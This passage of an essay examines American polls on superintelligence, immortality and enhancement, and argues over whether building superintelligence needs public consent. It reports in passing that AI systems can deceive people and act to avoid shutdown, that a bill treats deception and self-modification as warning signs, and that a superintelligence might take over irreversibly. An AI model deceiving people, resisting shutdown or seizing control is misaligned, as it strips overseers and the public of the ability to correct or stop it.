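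Teslo suspects that people reject these futures because they sense that they would lose leverage. Employers and governments need people's labour, which gives ordinary people some power over both. People could lose that power without any hostile act by a machine, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. A simpler explanation is that people like having jobs. In an earlier survey, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports strong support for the view that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Young people and non-voters were the most attracted to a life of pursuing their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30% thought it a good thing. Most respondents preferred a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. But the largest group also wanted every citizen to own an equal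 share of the robots, which suggests that they cared about power and money too.

Teslo adds that Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, so developers are asking people to run that risk for a future they do not want. Bostrom's formula for when to launch superintelligence includes the quality of life afterwards. By this formula, someone who expects her remaining life to grow from 40 years to 1,400 should accept a 10% risk even if each of those years is only a twentieth as good as a year now. If medicine would add only 20 years, she should refuse unless the new life is at least three-quarters as good. The public's dislike of the promised world is therefore a weak objection if Bostrom's medical forecast is right, but a strong one if the forecast is much too high.

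### How far to trust it

With 2,000 respondents, chance alone would usually move a result by only about two points. The wording of the questions matters more, but Teslo mostly summarises the questions. 58% of respondents would press the button to stop AI from advancing today, which would prevent anyone from building superintelligent agents, but only 45% wanted no such agents to exist. At least 13% would therefore press the button without ruling out the agents. They may have wanted a delay, or they may have considered each question separately.

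Blue Rose is the firm of David Shor, who is best known for advising Democrats. Teslo credits the November poll to the firm without mentioning a client. An earlier Blue Rose report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), had an openly political purpose. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) points out that the report's last slide identifies the messages that most increase "support for Democrats". ITIF, a Washington think tank, is not neutral either, since it generally favours rapid adoption of new technology.

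Its criticism of the questions is still good. One asked people to choose between helping American workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving technology companies incentives to innovate, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that nearly 60% chose the workers. Surprisingly, the figure was not higher. Someone who wanted both, or who thought innovation would create jobs, had no suitable answer.

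ITIF also complains that Blue Rose emphasized the 69% who expected superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful and played down a nearly even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. It dismisses superintelligence as science fiction. But people can be hopeful about AI that finds new medicines and still fear AI that outthinks everyone, and several companies now say they are building the second kind. ITIF's objections are to the earlier poll and would apply to the November one only where it also forced people into a bad choice. The button question may have done that, but asking people whether they want a world without work seems fairer.

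### Polls with interested backers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in October 2025 with more direct questions about superintelligence. The communications firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults and first showed them a description of "superhuman AI", another name for superintelligence. According to the description, supporters expected enormous benefits, critics feared extreme risks, and many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The claim about timing could have alarmed some respondents.

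In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those who said "never" were 30% of all respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, reports in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

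The 5% figure is misleading because it counts only people who wanted development to go "as quickly as possible". Others said that it should proceed through normal business processes, which describes what companies were doing in 2025 at least as well. Together the two groups came to 16%, which is still a small minority and would also have supported the institute's point.

Majorities of the same respondents saw good reasons to build superhuman AI: solving major scientific problems (67%), creating abundance (66%), ending disease, ageing and death (58%), and expanding human capabilities and consciousness (53%). Majorities also saw good reasons against it, including possible human extinction (66%) and the transformation of human society and values (61%). Many people evidently found the reasons on both sides persuasive and decided that developers should wait. Most of them seem to object to the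 danger rather than to transhumanist aims as such.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI's current abilities. Of those with high scores, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This is evidence against attributing the opposition to ignorance. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI systems can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measures how much bad news about AI someone has heard. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

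Bryson Gillette repeated the survey in September 2026 with 1,000 registered voters and a shorter definition of superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result: only 23% of Americans polled by the consultancy Public First thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The report's foreword, by the director of the ITIF-affiliated Center for Data Innovation, urges policymakers to build public support for AI, so it would be hard to attribute the low figure to a sponsor who wanted to frighten people.

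In the same survey, conducted in May 2024, 44% of respondents said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. That share has probably fallen, as company leaders have often talked about it in the two years since. The figure still matters for legitimacy because developers sometimes treat the lack of public resistance as a kind of permission, but for some years much of the public did not resist because it did not know what the companies were trying to build.

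Some of the Public First results favour the developers. More people thought a ban on new AI research was a bad idea than a good one. When respondents had to choose, 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier, and 35% preferred responsible development even if a country such as China took the lead. People who dislike the idea of superintelligence may dislike the idea of China building it even more.

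### Slowing AI or stopping it

In September 2026, two pollsters with no obvious stake in the issue asked, about a week apart, what American AI companies should do about how fast they develop AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the results and exact wording of both polls.

| What AI companies should do | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults | Quinnipiac University, 1,202 adults |
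|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

CBS asked about AI research and development in general. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", and its options for stopping and slowing both ended "until their safety can be evaluated". A temporary pause for safety is easier to support than an open-ended halt to all AI research, including research on cancer drugs. The two organisations also recruit people differently, but the wording probably explains most of why support for stopping was two and a half times as high in Quinnipiac's poll as in CBS's.

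CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its result as a wish to slow AI development but not to stop it. This helps to explain the Blue Rose poll, in which 58% said they would press the button, because the button gave them no option to slow development. In the CBS poll, 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and most of them wanted only to slow down. If the two polls reached similar people, many who chose the button would have preferred something milder. A campaigner who quotes the 58% as support for ending AI research therefore greatly overstates that support.

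Hendrix lists three more national polls from 2026, which again asked different questions. Across all five polls, 55% to 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted it to slow down or stop, depending on the wording. Only 1% to 8% wanted it to move faster.

Support for human control was even broader than support for slowing down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Some of the resistance may also be to the people in charge. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm on their own. People who gave these answers might accept a powerful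 AI from someone they trusted.

All these polls are American, and opinion elsewhere can be very different, as it can on brain implants. In a September 2026 poll in 34 countries for the *Economist*, nearly nine in ten respondents in Nigeria and Vietnam said that AI would improve their own lives (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). But people who expect AI to improve their lives may not want it to run the world.

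### Living for ever

Some transhumanist aims are popular. In *My hobby*, an AI researcher who blogs as nablatheta describes paying a polling company to ask Americans whether they would choose to live for ever in perfect health and youth, assuming they could change their minds if they got bored. Of those asked, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were not sure. The researcher, a self-described supporter of the idea, had expected it to be deeply unpopular.

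These polls are informal. The blog post does not name the polling company because the company's terms forbid customers to publish results alongside its name, so outsiders cannot check its methods. The post also gives no sample sizes for these polls. But the result on living for ever agrees reasonably well with Bryson Gillette's finding that 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI. The sponsor of that poll had no interest in making superhuman AI look attractive.

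| Idea | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Living for ever in health and youth, as a personal choice | 66% | 14% |
| Cognitive enhancement for all | 42% | 19% |
| Colonising space | 37% | 16% |
| Being preserved after death for later revival (cryonics) | 27% | 46% |
| Cheap, painless and safe changes to physical appearance | 23% | 37% |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% |

The 42% figure for cognitive enhancement fits Pew's finding that Americans like the idea of thinking faster more than they like the brain chip that would make it possible. However, about four in ten of nablatheta's respondents had no firm view.

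The promise that people could change their minds probably made immortality more attractive. Public First found a similar effect when it polled Americans about using AI to diagnose patients. Only 37% supported it when first asked, but 61% did if patients had a choice, and two-thirds were opposed if patients had to accept it.

Wanting a longer life for oneself is also different from supporting it as a public goal. nablatheta's respondents split evenly, with 35% on each side, on whether developing the technology for much longer healthy lives should be a top priority for humanity. A reader commenting on *My hobby* wondered how people would answer if asked whether the world would be better with immortality available to everyone. People who would happily take the treatment themselves might then worry more about immortal dictators.

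The last row of the table is the most important for Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence to save people from ageing. Most Americans in these polls would like to be saved from ageing, but hardly any thought building superintelligence was a good idea, so a developer can't count everyone who wants to live longer as a supporter of the method. In a version of the question about AI that improves itself, 12% thought it was a good idea and 69% a bad one.

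### Opinions on things that do not exist

People will give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. In the 1970s the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in and around Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975. There was no such law, but about a third of respondents said whether they would repeal it. Superintelligence is at least a real aim of real companies, but few people have had any reason to think about it for long. In nablatheta's polls only 36% of Americans could identify Sam Altman as an entrepreneur. (Another 5% thought he was a musician, an actor or a congressman.)

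Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worried about such "pseudo-opinions" when it polled Americans in April 2023 about a pause on some AI research, which an open letter had just demanded. Its question mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed. In this poll, 51% supported the pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov's versions of the question found 58% to 61% support, so more neutral wording lowered support, but supporters still far outnumbered opponents.

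Another Rethink Priorities question shows how much larger the effects of wording and answer options can be. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question with different wording and more answer options, and 48% expected more good than harm. A change in public opinion probably explains little of the difference.

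Answers about a world without work also depend on how the question is worded. Only 20% welcomed it in the Blue Rose poll. But when nablatheta described a world in which everyone could work on whatever they wanted and live well, while robots did the jobs nobody wanted, 51% thought it would be better and 25% worse. Blue Rose described people losing work, while nablatheta described them gaining freedom and still being able to work if they liked.

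nablatheta tested that explanation with a version in which magic provided everything people needed and nobody lost anything. Support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. A third version, in which everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, got 39% support, with 19% opposed. Most people would presumably accept a tenfold raise, so many respondents probably suspected a catch, or answered quickly and did not like the sound of it.

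People answering polls on hypothetical technology also don't have to pay for what they choose. Cryonics is one of the few ideas in nablatheta's list that people can already buy. If 27% of American adults wanted it, that would be about 70 million people, but only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up. Some of the gap is reasonable, because the question promised a successful revival and real companies cannot. The rest exists because people often don't act on ideas they like.

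Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone approves of where its makers are heading. Developers can argue against their critics that Americans say they distrust AI but use it anyway. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% had used AI tools to research things they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. But a commuter who drives every day can still want stricter limits on exhaust fumes, and people who buy today's chatbot can't avoid helping to fund the next one.

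These problems are good reason to distrust any single percentage, especially on a question with no settled meaning, but weaker reason to dismiss results that hold across different pollsters, sponsors and wordings. Support for building superintelligence was 23% in one poll and 6% in another, but no poll found it anywhere near half.

### What happened with test-tube babies

Even a firm opinion can change once a technology exists. Supporters of new technology have a favourite example in in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In 1969, when IVF was still an idea, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought it went against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in England in July 1978. Within weeks, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. By 2024, 82% told Gallup that it was morally acceptable. The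 three questions differed, so they do not measure a single trend exactly, but people had clearly changed their minds.

A developer could fairly expect the public to come to accept a drug that slowed ageing, and perhaps a safe implant, as it did IVF. Sceptics about IVF could look at Louise Brown, the first baby born through it, and see an ordinary child. They could refuse the treatment themselves, and other couples' use of it did not make them infertile or less able to find a job. Doctors could also have stopped if the early babies had been ill.

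A world run by superintelligence can't be tried on one family first, and people who disliked the result might not be able to end it. Even if people later approved, their approval would be hard to interpret, because a system able to run the world would presumably also be good at persuading people to like it.

People also choose IVF as an example because they already know that the public came to accept it. Genetically modified food has been on sale since the 1990s, and many shoppers still avoid it. Unlike with IVF, people have so far grown less hopeful about AI as they have used it more. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll that the Future of Life Institute cites, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. In September 2026, the share was 53%.

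### The five aims against the polls

How far AI leaders and the public differ depends on the aim. The table pairs a leader's statement on each aim with the most useful survey figure. The surveys are all American. The statements are personal views or forecasts, and only some describe what a company is trying to do.

| Aim | A leader's statement | Survey figure | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
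| Longer healthy life | Dario Amodei: AI may bring "a century of medical progress in a few years" | 66% would choose to live for ever in health and youth (nablatheta, informal) | No |
| Human enhancement | Peter Thiel wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and bodies | 42% favour cognitive enhancement for all and 19% oppose it (nablatheta, informal), but 78% would refuse a chip for faster thinking (Pew, 2021) | Depends on the method |
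| Merger | Sam Altman in 2017: "probably our best-case scenario" | No direct data; 72% of those with an opinion would ban robot-human hybrids (AIMS supplement, 2023) | Probably |
| Mind uploading | Sam Altman in 2016: he would love it | 59% oppose it (AIMS supplement, 2023) | Yes |
| Replacement by machines | Richard Sutton: succession is "inevitable", and people should be proud of it | No direct data; 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI (Blue Rose, 2026) | Almost certainly |

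## The demand that superintelligence wait for public consent

Polls have no legal force, so companies can go on trying to build superintelligence however many people object. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had sponsored one of the polls, published a 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

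Under the second condition, the prohibition would stay in place until the public wanted a particular superintelligence built, even if every scientist agreed that it was harmless.

### Who signed, and what they left open

The signatories agree on little else. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Another signatory is Prince Harry, whom Bloomberg named first in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

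Counts of the signatures differ, probably because they date from different times. The newsletter reported over 50,000, and the Statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords said there were more than 100,000. Even that is about one person in 83,000 worldwide, and all of them chose to sign, so the list cannot show that the public agrees. It is better evidence that the demand does not depend on one set of beliefs, which matters for Rawls's test of public reason. Bannon and Rice presumably have different reasons for wanting a say over superintelligence, but each can accept the demand without adopting the other's politics.

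The Statement leaves most of the practical questions open. It doesn't specify whether "public" means Americans or everyone, how large a majority would be "strong", who would measure it, or who would enforce the prohibition. The definition of superintelligence is also a little uncertain. A note above the Statement describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement uses "most", so a company's AI could meet the second definition years before the first.

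Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, added to the uncertainty by saying that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. This reading fits the first condition well, but making the system safer cannot satisfy the second.

The institute had a decent reason to keep the demand vague. It wanted to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and many of them would not have supported a detailed treaty. But anyone who wants the demand to become law has to fill in the details.

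### From the Statement to a bill

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March 2026. Its website describes it as a declaration for keeping humans in charge of AI and lists more than 40 organisations as endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). A union's endorsement is slightly more representative than a celebrity's signature because union leaders answer to their members, though members seldom vote on endorsements like this.

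In Britain, the demand reached Parliament through the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, for its support.

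In the second debate recorded in Hansard (2026), about half of the ten members who spoke before the minister supported a moratorium or prohibition. The Bishop of Hereford thought a ban was the only safe course until machines could have wisdom and love as well as intelligence. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, believed that nobody could enforce one and supported Baroness Harding's proposal for an ethics commission instead. Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government would not suppress the research at all.

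Most of the debate was about losing control of AI. Only two speakers, Baroness Foster and Lord Clement-Jones, mentioned public agreement as a condition for going ahead, both in passing. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not commit the government to a moratorium and declined to speculate about legislation. She called public trust vital because it would help people to adopt AI. The Statement's signatories want public approval to decide whether superintelligence goes ahead, whereas the minister treated approval as something to build during development.

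Five days later Lord Leong told the House that the government would legislate "where necessary" (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. A former Defence Secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI as he retired from the Lords, compared the threat to nuclear war. The campaign made much of its progress in the Lords, which British voters do not elect.

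American legislators went further on 23 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI short of that until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

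The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include a system's ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Today's models can already deceive people, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how strictly the department read that phrase. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

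Cappelletti describes the ban as permanent, whereas the Statement's prohibition would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Some of the coalition disliked turning the principle into law. The Alliance for Secure AI had endorsed the Declaration, but its chief executive did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

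### The argument from consent

Sam Altman made a case for public consent in 2016, when he told *The New Yorker* that if he were not involved in OpenAI, he would wonder why the people who were "get to decide what happens to me". He said OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a Truthdig essay by Émile Torres, quotes this promise and says OpenAI never kept it. Torres calls the race a form of tyranny because a few companies are imposing a technology on everyone without asking.

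Without the rhetoric, the argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence would change life for everyone.
2. People who disliked the result could not reverse it.
3. They could not escape it either, by moving abroad or declining to use it.
4. If a change has all of these features, the people it affects must authorise it first.
5. They have not authorised superintelligence.
6. So developers should not build it until they do.

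Many inventions satisfy the first premise, so the second premise, if true, is what makes superintelligence different. The steam engine changed life for nearly everyone without a public vote, and it was hard to escape. But legislatures kept the power to limit working hours, inspect boilers and tax factory owners, so people who had never agreed to the steam engine could still decide much about how they lived with it.

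Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. On this view, such a machine might be very useful without being able to take charge of anything. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He is right about the trend, but it doesn't follow that people would be unable to switch off a machine that outthinks them, and Mustafa Suleyman's plan for Microsoft depends on their being able to.

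The best support for the second premise comes from people who want to build superintelligence quickly. President Trump said in September 2026, according to Roll Call, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." In the Lords debate, Lord Markham called it "probably a winner-takes-all world". If the first country to succeed gained a lasting advantage over all the others, they could not reverse the result. Nor could that country's own citizens if a few people controlled the machine.

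The fourth premise is a version of the all-affected principle, limited to changes that people can neither undo nor avoid. This limit is useful because it excludes people who object to a neighbour's implant. Most of the objections are to this premise.

### Whether lawful work needs permission

Developers can reply that they are private citizens doing lawful work, and that a company no more needs a public mandate to train a model than a baker needs one to open a shop.

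This describes the law accurately, but the Statement is a request to change the law, and being legal today is not much of a reason for something to stay legal. The bakers' rules also don't apply to every business. A company that wants to build a nuclear power station or sell a new heart drug must first persuade a regulator, because a mistake would harm people who could not protect themselves. Casar complained that AI companies rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry". That is an exaggeration, but it is true of the industries most people consider dangerous.

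A licence from a safety regulator would meet only half of the demand, though. Nuclear inspectors decide whether a reactor is safe, but elected governments decide whether to use nuclear power, and some, such as Germany's, have rejected it.

### Four ways to count consent

A more serious worry is that a consent rule gives everyone a veto. Superintelligence would affect about 8.3 billion people. If each of them must consent, the rule amounts to a permanent ban, because that many people will never all agree. The same rule would have prevented vaccination, compulsory schooling and the abolition of slavery.

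The reply is that groups can authorise things without unanimity, as they do in every election. But different ways of counting consent give different results. The table uses the 64% in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey who wanted superhuman AI delayed until it is shown to be safe, or never built, because the Future of Life Institute published that figure with the Statement. Suppose the proposal is to let companies go ahead now. The last column shows the results if 64% had been in favour instead.

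| Standard | What would meet it | With 64% against | If 64% were in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every affected person agrees | Not met | Not met |
| Referendum majority | More than half of those who vote say yes | Not met, and yes would probably lose | Not met until a vote takes place, though yes would probably win |
| Vote of the legislature | Elected representatives pass a law to authorise it | Not met | Not met until they vote |
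| No sustained majority objection | No majority keeps objecting over a long period | Probably not met | Met, if opinion stays that way |

If consent must be unanimous, a single objector is enough to block superintelligence, whatever the survey found. A referendum is closer to what most people mean by asking the public. Going by the survey, at most 36% of adults would vote yes, so yes could win only if they turned out at more than 64/36, or about 1.8 times, the rate of opponents. If 40% of opponents voted, more than 71% of everyone else would need to vote yes. This is unlikely, but campaigns do change minds, and the survey took place without one.

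The survey doesn't show how a legislature would vote. Members of Congress consider donors, party leaders and other issues that affect their re-election, and the poor prospects of the Sanders-Casar bill show how far they can depart from a poll. That may be a defect in Congress, but it may also be what representatives are for, since, unlike survey respondents, they have to think about China and cancer research at the same time.

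The last standard is the easiest for developers to meet, because silence counts as permission. One survey cannot show that an objection is sustained. Bryson Gillette asked registered voters a different question in September 2026, and 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, so two surveys about a year apart have found that a majority objects. Someone would still have to decide how many more such surveys would show sustained objection. This standard also gives developers a reason to keep the public uninformed, since people seldom object to something they don't know about.

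In the last column, the survey meets only one of the four standards even when the public agrees with the developers. A poll is evidence of how people might decide, whereas consent is the decision. If 64% of patients with a bad knee tell a researcher that they would have the operation, a surgeon still needs each patient's consent before operating. The respondents in Bryson Gillette's survey knew that their answers would have no effect, and the other 99.999% of American adults had not appointed them to decide.

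Campaigners blur this distinction too. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in Hardin's announcement, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK ..." He was referring to a survey of 2,000 Americans that the institute sponsored.

The survey is still more of a problem for the developers than for the campaigners. If a change needs authorisation, the people who want to make it have to obtain it. Even a favourable poll would not give the developers the public's consent, and an unfavourable one should make them doubt that they would get it.

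Of the four meanings of "strong public buy-in", a vote of the legislature seems the most workable within one country, provided that voters knew about the question at the previous election and could vote the members out at the next. But people abroad would have no say, and one country's legislature could not authorise superintelligence on their behalf.

### Minorities who want to change themselves

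Majorities can be wrong about what other people should be free to do. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between white and Black people, and a rule requiring strong public buy-in would have made such couples wait for decades. Transhumanists are a small and rather unpopular minority, so they have reason to worry when others propose to vote on their plans.

In a 2001 essay, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg gave them a principle to appeal to: morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body as one wishes or to leave it alone. Max More had used the term before him. Sandberg derives this right from more familiar ones, arguing that a person with a right to live and to seek happiness must also have a right to control her body, since she needs it for both, and that controlling it includes changing it. He treats morphological freedom as a negative right,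 so others must not interfere but don't have to help or pay. It also protects people from alterations they don't want. A deaf man who is content to be deaf could cite it against a doctor who insisted on curing him.

In a Pew survey, 20% of Americans said they would want a chip implant for faster thinking, and 78% said they would not. If the chip were safe, the 78% would need a better reason to forbid it than their own reluctance or a feeling that implants are creepy.

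But morphological freedom covers only the body of the person who claims it, so it cannot justify building a superintelligence. Handing political control to a machine changes the government for everyone, including those who refused, so individual consent is not enough to justify it. An implant with an off switch is nearly the opposite case. The user can give valid consent to it, and a referendum on whether she may have one would be an intrusion.

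Mind uploading involves both private and public decisions. If uploading ever works, an adult might reasonably claim the right to try it on herself. But suppose she then made a million copies, each of which thought of itself as a citizen. If they could all vote, they could outvote the residents of Boston, and if none of them could, a million thinking people would have no say in the laws that governed them. Her right over her own mind does not settle whether the copies should vote, so it might be up to her whether to undergo the procedure, and up to the public how many copies she could make and what political rights they would have.

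### When refusing costs a job

Even an implant can stop being a purely personal matter once people compete for work. Suppose two equally good accountants apply for the same job, which is worth $50,000 more than either could earn elsewhere. If only one had an implant, that accountant would be the clear favourite. For each of them, the surgery, the risk and their dislike of the idea amount to a cost of $10,000.

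| | The other has no implant | The other has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| She has no implant | $25,000 | $0 |
| She has an implant | $40,000 | $15,000 |

Without implants, each applicant has an even chance of getting the job, and that chance is worth $25,000 on average. If only one of them has an implant, she gets the job and keeps $40,000 after the implant's $10,000 cost. If both have one, their chances are even again, but each has spent $10,000. Each is therefore better off with the implant, whatever the other does. So both have the operation and end up with $15,000 on average, when they could have had $25,000 by both refusing.

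Nobody forced either of them, and each understood the consent form they signed. Yet both would have preferred that neither had an implant, and neither could have brought that about alone. The 60% of Americans who told Pew they expected people to feel pressure to get a chip were probably imagining something like this.

The example leaves out the benefits to everyone else. If the implant made accountants productive enough to earn each of them an extra $10,000 or more, regardless of who got the post, they would be no worse off than before, and their clients would have better accounts. Education is partly like this. People use it to compete for position, but they also learn useful skills, and few would ban it just because it puts pressure on those who dislike school. Whether implants would be more like education or an arms race depends on how much they improve the work.

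Athletes face the same problem with doping and have agreed to ban it, because a runner who wants to compete without drugs can do so only if the others can't use them. Employers could agree not to ask about implants, or the law could forbid them to ask, but that would not help much when the boss can see who finishes their work first. A stronger rule might ban implants in certain professions.

Morphological freedom includes a right not to change, so its supporters can't dismiss the accountant's difficulty. But any rule that protects her restricts people who want an implant and limits their right to use it. A reasonable compromise is to let individuals decide whether to have an implant and let a legislature decide where employers may make use of it. The legislature can repeal that rule if it turns out badly.

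### Delay and the people who die waiting

For those who hope that superintelligence will cure ageing, waiting for consent means that people will die who might have been saved. About 62 million people die every year without having agreed to wait, and their deaths are irreversible. A more serious problem for the argument from consent is that its premises also seem to apply to a prohibition. A worldwide ban would affect everyone, and an 85-year-old could neither escape it nor live long enough to see it repealed.

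*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, gives a definite delay to work with. In it the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040, although it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, as Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, explain. They call this Plan A and offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. About 620 million people would die in those ten years at today's rate. Make the assumption most favourable to speed, that superintelligence would have saved every one of them. If the delay lowers the chance of killing all 8.3 billion people by an amount d, it saves more lives than it costs when

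d × 8.3 billion > 620 million,

which means a reduction of at least 7.5 percentage points. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On the higher figure the delay is worth it if ten years of research would remove about 22% of the danger, and on the lower one if it would remove about 37%. Pinker considers such forecasts far too gloomy, and if the true risk is below 7.5%, no amount of research could justify the wait on this calculation. With less optimistic assumptions about medicine, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

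The calculation counts lives but doesn't cover who should decide. It does suggest that "delay causes deaths" is an argument about how long to wait, and the old and ill should have a large part in that discussion. That doesn't entitle a company to decide for them, and many 85-year-olds might prefer not to put their grandchildren at risk.

Alexander's open letter contains the best-known recent attack on waiting for ever. In a passage that Torres quotes, he contrasts giving scientists the time and resources to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI to want what people want) with permanently banning smarter-than-human AI, which he says would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The "early grave" presumably refers to deaths that better technology could have prevented, or to some other disaster destroying civilisation first.

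Torres takes this to mean that Alexander finds a future without superintelligence unacceptable, and other readers were shocked that someone so worried about AI still wanted superintelligence built. But Alexander still supports a global pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. His objection applies to the Sanders-Casar bill and hardly at all to the Statement, whose prohibition is meant to be temporary.

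The Statement's prohibition could still become permanent. If scientists solved the alignment problem and the public kept saying no, the prohibition would last as long as the refusal did, and the result would be what Alexander calls a permanent childhood. He would then have a strong reason to keep trying to persuade people, but "childhood" is a poor word for adults who have considered an offer and turned it down. Any later Congress could also repeal even a permanent ban, but it could not reverse a takeover by a superintelligence.

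*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on LessWrong at the end of November, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into a long AI winter. "If no one builds it, everyone dies," wolajacy writes. Investors do scare easily, but a pause under the Statement would end with scientists agreeing that the technology was safe and the public asking for it, and it is hard to believe that nobody would then fund it.

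Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, does not solve the problem of consent either. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that none could dominate. According to Torres, it ends with people willingly handing all power to trustworthy AIs. Ten years of careful research might make that safer, but someone would still have to ask people whether they want it.

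### Rivals who will not wait

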